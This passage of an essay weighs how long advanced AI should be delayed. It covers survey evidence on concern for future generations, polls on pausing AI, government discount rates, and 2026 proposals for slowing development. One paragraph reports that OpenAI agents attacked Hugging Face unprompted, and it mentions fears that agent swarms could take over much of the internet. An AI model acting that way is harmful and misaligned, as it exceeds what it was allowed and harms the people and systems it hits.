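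This result may not hold in other settings. Stijn Bruers, who assessed it in The Unjournal's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, has weak confidence in it because he expects people's answers to depend on which populations they can choose between. When Schubert and colleagues asked about a happy person instead of an extremely happy one, the average answer was 4.5, close to neutral.

People also gave suffering more weight when they judged a whole population. They thought about 62% of its members would have to be happy for it to be worth existing, even when happiness and suffering were equally intense. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a related finding that people wanted roughly 100 happy lives for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. Many people who would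 be unmoved by the loss of a happy future might therefore be persuaded to delay advanced AI by concern about a miserable one.

"Astronomical Waste" gives the number of future people much more weight than the public seems to. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 Americans about civilisations that would last for millions of years without crowding or shortages. Respondents preferred 10,000 happy inhabitants to 1,000, but one billion to ten billion. The median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. If this is how people value the future, showing them that space could hold 10^38 lives would barely raise their w. But the study varied how many people were alive at once and kept the civilisation's duration fixed, whereas extinction would shorten that duration.

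### Future people against the living

Large majorities endorse concern for future generations when the question doesn't specify what people would have to give up. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility to future generations*, analysed responses that 109,513 people in 34 European countries gave between 2009 and 2011 to the statement that society needs to reform for the benefit of future generations, "even if that means making some sacrifices now". More than 70% agreed in most countries, and more than half agreed in every country except Latvia (48%). Respondents could agree with only a small sacrifice in mind, such as a slightly higher pension age.

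Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, in *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?*, likewise found that most people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China say they care about future generations. Martínez and Winter (2023), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations*, report that legal experts and laypeople, whatever their gender, culture or politics, think the law should protect the long-term future much more than it does. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, the gap between the protection people want and the protection they think exists is widest for people in the far future. The gap could be widest there because respondents think such people have almost no protection now, even if they don't want to protect them the most.

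People are less willing to help future generations when doing so means letting living people die. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, asked 5,095 Americans to choose between saving fewer people today for certain and saving more people in later generations with less certainty. As the chance of saving the future people fell, respondents increasingly chose to save people today, especially when the future people were many generations away. Expected value explains part of this shift, because a one-in-ten chance of saving ten people saves one on average, but it doesn't explain why distance in time also mattered.

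This choice is closer to the decision about delaying AI, but the future people in the experiment will exist and need rescue, whereas a failed AI launch would prevent later generations from existing.

Agneman, Henriks and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, come closest to measuring how concern declines for generations further in the future. They surveyed 1,615 adults in Sweden, told them how many descendants they could expect over the next 250 years, and asked them to divide an imaginary stock of resources among people living today, in 2100, in 2300 and in 2500. The average respondent gave the present generation the largest share and gave each later generation less than the one before.

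The curve that fitted best combines an immediate drop in concern between the present generation and all later ones with a further decline over time. It fitted only slightly better than the steady decline in the dynastic model, where concern falls by the same proportion from each generation to the next. If this curve is right, people favor their own generation but distinguish less sharply among later ones, and their total concern for the distant future could be larger than the first drop suggests.

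The split does not translate directly into a value of w. Respondents may have left less to the people of 2300 because they expected those people to be richer, and no option involved anyone's death. The task also affected other answers. People who completed it first rated their support for costly climate policies about 0.4 points higher on a ten-point scale than people who had not yet seen it, so concern for descendants seems to depend partly on whether people have just been reminded of them.

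### Polls on slowing or banning advanced AI

In 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that 63% of voters said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. More recent polls also show majorities for restraint, though the size of the majority depends on the options respondents are given.

A Quinnipiac University poll asked Americans to choose among four speeds of AI development. According to El Balad's Arabic news report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 30% wanted to pause powerful AI until its safety could be assessed, 47% wanted to slow it down for the same purpose, 14% wanted to keep the present pace and 5% wanted to go faster. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026 asked whether a slowdown would be good or bad. According to The Straits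 Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said good, 13% said bad, and the rest were unsure or did not answer.

Two other polls from the same month measured support for stopping or pausing AI. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few of 2,051 respondents wanted to stop AI completely. In Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported a bill that would pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. These results can both be true if people want to keep the AI they know but never build the kind that could escape control. But the second poll combined the pause and the ban in one question, so some supporters may have wanted only the pause.

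Most of these polls came after a wave of warnings from researchers and executives at AI companies, and 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed the news about calls for a slowdown. Their answers may partly reflect that month's mood, but the 2023 result suggests that opposition to superintelligence was widespread before then.

A Politico poll of 2,064 adults comes closest to showing tolerance of extinction risk. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These groups total 63%, but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of respondents saw a moderate risk or worse and did not choose to pause. Some may think the benefits are worth the danger. Others may doubt that a pause would work or fear losing to China, a worry that CBS News found to be common.

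It is also unclear what people picture when they hear about such dangers. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 respondents rated possible developments over the next ten years. On a scale where −100 is the most negative rating, they gave AI that humans can no longer control −46 and AI that reduces people's need for personal relationships −49. If they had imagined that losing control meant everyone would die, they would hardly have rated the two so similarly.

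### Age and parenthood

One poll fits the timing models' prediction that young people should want a longer delay than old people. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, and that people under 30 are more concerned than people over 60. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives the shares as 70% for the younger group and 60% for the older. The gap is small, though, and young workers have other reasons to worry, such as jobs. CBS News found that views did not closely follow age.

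Evidence on age and concern for posterity is also mixed. Younger Swedes left more to future generations in the experiment by Agneman and colleagues, but across the 34 European countries age was almost unrelated to willingness to make sacrifices. The published accounts of the AI polls do not compare parents with people who have no children, a comparison that would help show whether people want slower AI development out of concern for their families.

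### How a survey could measure the weight on the future

None of these studies measures w. They also don't ask how large a chance of extinction people would accept in return for a much longer life, or how many years they would wait. Aaronson's 2% is one person's answer to the first question. The questionnaire for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asks how likely respondents think AI is to cause extinction and how fast they want it developed, but it doesn't mention what people would lose if development went slower.

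A survey could measure this tradeoff directly by asking respondents to choose between pairs of launch dates, after telling them how each date would affect their own chance of a 1,400-year life and humanity's chance of survival. The figures below are from the worked case, for someone with 40 years left. A real survey would adjust them to each respondent's age.

| Choice of launch date | Own chance of the long life | Humanity's chance of survival | Value of w if she picks the later date |
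|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 15 years | 64% or 62% | 82% or 88% | Above 0.4 |
| 15 or 25 years | 62% or 52% | 88% or 94% | Above 1.7 |
| 25 or 38 years | 52% or 38% | 94% or 95% | Above 9 |

A woman who prefers 15 years to both 10 and 25 has a w between 0.4 and 1.7. These choices involve probabilities that people can picture, such as one in two, and avoid the tiny ones that respondents handle badly.

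Disbelief is harder to avoid. Someone who regards a 1,400-year life as fantasy sees no loss in waiting, so she would pick the latest date and appear to care a great deal about future generations. The survey would therefore have to ask whether respondents believe in the longer life and whether they want it. It could also offer different groups 20, 100 or 1,400 extra years. If w measures real concern for the future, it should change predictably with the number of extra years offered, since each unit of w is worth one such life.

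The beneficiaries should also vary. Some respondents would see the chance that their living children survive, and others the chance for unborn grandchildren or for strangers in 2300. One group would be told that a failed launch would leave everyone infertile but able to live out a normal life. This would separate concern for later generations from horror at mass death, which seems to have dominated responses to the plain version of the extinction experiment.

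Answers would still be hypothetical, so respondents could sound generous towards future generations without giving up any money. Agneman and colleagues used no real money either, but they cite experiments in which real payments made little difference to how widely people extended their moral concern, though those payments were small. To check the answers, researchers could give each respondent a cash prize, let them donate part of it to work on preventing extinction, and see whether the people with the highest measured w gave the most.

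## How people, governments and AI developers treat later generations

People's behavior may reveal more about their concern for future generations than their answers to polls do. In the forum discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper, Oliver Habryka claimed that people care strongly, if not very coherently, about humanity's future. Another commenter replied that this claim seems false by almost every measure, citing falling birth rates, people's saving habits and emissions that keep rising despite decades of debate. Habryka pointed to climate plans that run for decades and rules for storing nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on amenities for the current population, and may even harm future generations on balance by leaving them large debts.

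### Births, savings, emissions and debt

The world average birth rate fell to 2.25 children per woman in 2024, about one fewer than in 1990, according to the United Nations. But many people have fewer children than they want. In a 2025 UN Population Fund survey of 14 countries, 39% of respondents said that money had limited or would limit the size of their family. A couple who stop at one child may also care a great deal about whether that child and other people's children have a future.

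Low fertility weakens concern for the future that runs only through the family. In the dynastic model, a mother of two who values each child's welfare at 0.3 of her own gives the future a weight, w, of 1.5. If parents had an average of 1.5 children and valued each child just as much, w would fall to about 0.8.

Saving is harder to interpret, because people save for their own old age and for emergencies as well as for their heirs. Wojciech Kopczuk and Joseph Lupton tried to separate these motives in *To Leave or Not to Leave* (2007), a study of elderly single Americans. They estimated that about three-quarters wanted to leave something behind, and that this wish accounted for roughly half of the wealth they would bequeath. Most heirs are already alive, so bequests are better evidence of concern for living relatives than for the unborn.

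The Global Carbon Project estimated that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025. In the same year, the world was investing about twice as much in clean energy as in oil, gas and coal, according to the International Energy Agency. Climate policy is a poor test of how much people care about later generations, because a country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost and receives a small share of the benefit. Its citizens could care deeply about the people of 2100 and still wait for other countries to act. Long-range plans, such as Britain's legal target for 2050, are also weak evidence because later governments can drop them. The United States, for example, left the Paris climate agreement in January 2026.

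Nuclear waste rules cover much longer periods than the centuries Habryka mentioned. For a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, American regulators set radiation limits for the next million years. The limit for people living more than 10,000 years from now is nearly seven times higher than the limit for earlier generations, partly because forecasts so far ahead are uncertain. The United States never finished the repository, and spent fuel from its power stations remains in temporary storage. Finland has built a repository more than 400 metres down in bedrock. The Finns have therefore paid for some protection of people in the distant future, though they also wanted to solve a present political problem.

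Bostrom's example of public debt is weaker than it looks. American federal debt is about as large as a year's national output, but later generations will inherit the bonds as well as the duty to repay them. They lose mainly if the borrowing displaces investment that would have made them richer. Voters may also expect their grandchildren to be richer than they are, and see nothing wrong in leaving them some of the debt. In Robert Barro's 1974 model, parents who care about their children offset the debt by leaving larger bequests.

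None of these cases involves the end of humanity, which is what the two sides disagreed about. Habryka accepted that governments care less about future people than about present ones, but he objected that Bostrom's calculation gives future people no weight at all, which is wrong if governments have even modest concern for them. Bostrom claimed only that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to treating all possible people equally. Both claims can be true, and they are consistent with any w from slightly above zero to very large.

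Bostrom also observed that voters care relatively little about living foreigners. Governments therefore don't follow the rule for people now alive either, because that rule counts foreigners as much as citizens.

### Official discount rates

When governments appraise a flood wall or a safety rule, they discount later costs and benefits at a set yearly rate. Since 2003, the British Treasury's manual, the *Green Book*, has used 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for the 50 years after that. For effects on health and life, the rate starts at 1.5%. American agencies use both 3% and 7% under Circular A-4, guidance issued in 2003. The Biden administration replaced that guidance in 2023 and set a rate of 2% for the coming decades, but the Trump administration restored the older version in 2025.

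Suppose a British flood wall will prevent £1 million of damage in 50 years. Its present value is

£1,000,000 / (1.035^30 × 1.03^20) ≈ £197,000.

The same calculation with each official rate gives these values for a benefit of one million pounds or dollars.

| Official rate | Benefit in 50 years | Benefit in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, standard | £197,000 | £51,000 |
| United Kingdom, health and life | £495,000 | £275,000 |
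| United States, 3% | $228,000 | $52,000 |
| United States, 7% | $34,000 | $1,200 |

These figures reflect more than the value that officials place on later people. The Treasury's 3.5% has three parts. Two percentage points reflect economic growth, because an extra pound does less good to someone richer. One point covers the chance that a catastrophe or upheaval wipes out the project's benefits. Only the remaining half point is pure time preference, the part that philosophers object to. At 0.5% a year, the welfare of someone living a century from now counts for 61% as much as that of someone living today.

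The American 7% rate is instead an estimate of what private investment earns before tax, so discounting at that rate tests whether the money would grow faster elsewhere. An agency that applied it to lives would still count about 870 deaths a century from now as equal to one today. The guidance lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects later generations.

The worked case assumes a 50% launch risk that falls by a tenth each year. With the Treasury's 0.5% pure time preference and a 0.1% background extinction rate, the whole-future timing rule gives a best delay of 21 to 38 years, depending on how much better life would be after the launch. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics used the same 0.1% rate for extinction specifically. Using the Treasury's full one-percentage-point allowance for catastrophe as the extinction rate would shorten the delay to 13 to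 17 years, but that allowance also covers wars and disruptions that humanity would survive.

Official British practice, applied to launching AI, would favour a longer wait than the 9.4 years that suit people now alive, but officials don't apply it that way. They discount benefits to people they expect to exist, and a standard appraisal of a deadly risk leaves out generations that would never be born.

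### Catastrophes in ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that leaving out future generations matters less than one might think. Governments already pay to reduce the risk of death on roads and in factories, up to a certain amount per life saved. If they applied the same standard to nuclear war, pandemics and AI, they would spend far more on preventing catastrophe than they do now, even counting only their own living citizens.

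The United States has about 340 million people, and its agencies value a life at around $10 million. Reducing the chance that everyone dies by a tenth of a percentage point would therefore save about 340,000 American lives in expectation, worth $3.4 trillion. A programme that achieved this for a few hundred billion dollars would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test many times over. As with Jones's safety budgets, it is uncertain how much risk the money would remove.

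Shulman and Thornley think cost-benefit analysis gives a democratic government a better argument for reducing the risk of catastrophe than the welfare of all future generations does. If every possible future life counted in full, a government could have to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. Shulman and Thornley think policies based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk almost as much. They would also have the government spend whatever citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future, which might fund measures that do little for most living people, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild.

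Their argument also affects what one can infer from low spending. Toby Ord reported in *The Precipice* (2020) that the body overseeing the ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. This doesn't show that governments don't care about later generations if the budget is also far too small to keep living voters safe. In that case something else must be keeping it low, such as inattention or the hope that other countries will pay, and would do so even if voters cared a great deal about later generations.

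The argument applies less directly to delay, which leads to deaths as well as financial losses. About 0.9% of Americans die each year. If a successful launch would have saved all of them, a year's wait must lower the launch risk by up to about 0.9 percentage points to be worthwhile for living Americans. The required reduction is smaller if the launch is likely to fail anyway. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can therefore support a pause while safety research is progressing quickly, but not the last decades of a 38-year wait.

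### Calls for delay in 2026

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Reece (2026) quoted on his blog on 28 July 2026. They wanted the world to have "the option to buy time", which people could spend on dealing with new dangers, improving security and supervising the technology more closely. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and stressed that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. All three uses of the extra time would benefit both living people and later generations.

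Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He opens by recalling that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He nevertheless argues for slowing down, for two reasons, neither of which refers to people not yet born. The first is that AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

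He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. In 2023, when other researchers and executives called for a pause of at least six months, he saw little use for the time because, in his view, studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He argues that current models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal. In the timing models' terms, he believes the safety progress rate, r, has risen, so a year of waiting achieves more now than it would have in 2023.

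The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused training on its newest model for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it put new guardrails in place. The reported reason had to do with control over the company's own systems.

The American and Chinese governments responded to Amodei with arguments about national power. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. Neither government objected that sick people would die waiting. This fits Bostrom's remark that governments favour their own citizens over other living people. Each government was concerned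 with its own nation, including its future, and none of the four groups in the timing models quite matches that.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and the benefits are great. He again begins with medicine, explaining that he left biology for AI hoping to speed up the search for treatments. But he supports a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

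He also rejects comparing AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on what developers do. This is a useful correction to the timing models, in which risk falls as the years pass, because time alone doesn't make AI safer. If developers spend a pause waiting for permission to continue, the rate of safety progress, r, may be close to zero, and a pause with no safety progress is worthless to every group. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts research on safety and security, so it at least gives that work a head start. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts but doesn't really argue that careful developers can make the risks very small.

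Critics who want a much longer delay come closest to the whole-future objective. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) acknowledges many possible reasons for slowing down but focuses on minimising existential risk. Lifland (2026), writing for the same group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research as soon as possible and prevent the development of existentially dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. He gives no weight in this goal to deaths during the wait. That resembles Binder's model, although someone could also support the same policy because they think the risk to living people is very high.

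### The proposed delays and the models

Lifland estimated how long Anthropic's measures would delay more powerful AI. His figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Stated length | Projected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing the first stage of training for one model | At least six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| Waiting before using each new model to improve later ones | 14 days | Full automation of AI research arrives 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work 4 weeks later |
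| The same wait, required by law | 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later, and 3.5 to 5 months later |

The six-week postponement has little effect because other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. A waiting period can delay later milestones by more than its own length because it applies again to each new model. The projections for the waiting periods assume that developers keep to them for as long as progress is rapid.

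A two-week pause can be justified without counting later generations. In the worked case, two weeks of safety research lower a 50% risk by about 0.2 percentage points, which saves 16 million living people in expectation, while about 2.4 million people die in that time. At the same rate of safety progress, the pause is expected to save more people than die during it whenever the risk is above roughly 7%.

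Amodei's extra year or two is harder to compare with the models' results. The best delay for people now alive, 9.4 years, runs from today until launch and includes the time it takes to build the system, while his extra time is added to the building time. A closer comparison assumes that the system is ready and that research halves the remaining risk every two years, which would fit his claim that the risk would fall greatly. A pause of one to two years is then best for people now alive if the risk starts between 9% and 13%. Under the whole-future rule, the best pause with the same inputs is 10 or 11 years. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is about 6 years for people now alive and about 15 years under the whole-future rule.

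The delay Amodei proposes is therefore about the right length for someone who counts only living people and thinks the risk is around one in ten. It is much too short for someone who wants to maximise humanity's chance of survival, unless research goes even faster. Lifland thinks many years are needed, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. He and Amodei may disagree more about how fast safety research can go than about whose welfare counts.

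### How a pause can go wrong

In the models, a pause lasts exactly as long as planned. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a real pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI. Several would make the eventual launch more dangerous. Work could move to less careful developers, or into military programmes exempt from the rules. Countries that suspected each other of cheating could race in secret. Officials could impose paperwork that crowds out real safety research. An increase in launch risk harms living people and later generations in about the same proportion, so these dangers matter about equally whether or not one counts later generations.

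A pause could also come too early. Bostrom worries that people would find it pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered, or that ignored warnings would discredit the people who gave them. Events since 2023 give this worry mixed support. Developers ignored the call for a six-month pause, and The Indian Express recounts that critics came to mock people who warned of extinction as "doomers". But three years later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow down, and the heads of rival companies endorsed Amodei's essay.

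Bostrom suggests that a long pause could cause a recession and make people more pessimistic and hostile to one another. Hard times would directly harm living people, but a recession would matter to later generations mainly if it led to a war or some other lasting damage. A surveillance state set up to enforce a worldwide ban could affect later generations more than people now alive, who might live under it for a few decades, because it could outlast its purpose and remain in power for centuries.

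Counting later generations has its largest effect on the weight given to the danger that a temporary pause might never end. For people now alive, a 100-year ban would be almost as bad as a permanent one, since nearly all of them would die before it was lifted. Later generations could recover from a 100-year ban, because humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving the century at a background extinction rate of 0.1% a year, and the launch at the end could be very safe. A permanent ban would deprive them of everything a successful launch could have given them.

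In the earlier example, each year of waiting carried a 1% chance of a permanent ban. The next table extends that example to people now alive and to a ban that eventually ends.

| Ban that the pause might become | Best delay for people now alive | Best delay for the whole future |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| A ban of 100 years | 7.1 years | 32 years |
| A permanent ban | 6.9 years | 16 years |

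The kind of ban makes little difference to people now alive, but it shifts the best date for the whole future by 16 years. It therefore matters a lot whether a ban could last forever. One commenter on Bostrom's paper expected even a totalitarian order to collapse eventually without a superintelligence to maintain it, and saw no need to hurry for the sake of the long-term future.

The danger of a permanent ban complicates the case for a long delay for the sake of later generations. Bostrom thinks the safest kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But leads are short, and according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back a model called Mythos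 from February to June. Rivals also have little reason to match a pause they cannot verify. According to the same article, outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's later six-week delay because the company is the only source for both the old and new dates.

A government moratorium could last longer, and an international prohibition longer still. Lifland thinks international agreement is probably necessary, because America's lead over China is far shorter than the many years he wants. Bostrom considers a strictly enforced agreement the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue in any country. He sees more promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors confirm that the biggest data centres are idle.

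Negotiators could reduce the chance of a longer ban becoming permanent by making it expire unless its members voted to renew it. If this cut the yearly chance of a permanent ban from 1% to 0.1%, the best delay for the whole future would rise from 16 years to 31. However, members might renew the ban out of habit, and by the time of a vote some might have grown used to a world in which nobody builds advanced AI. The ban could also expire on schedule when the safety work has fallen behind.
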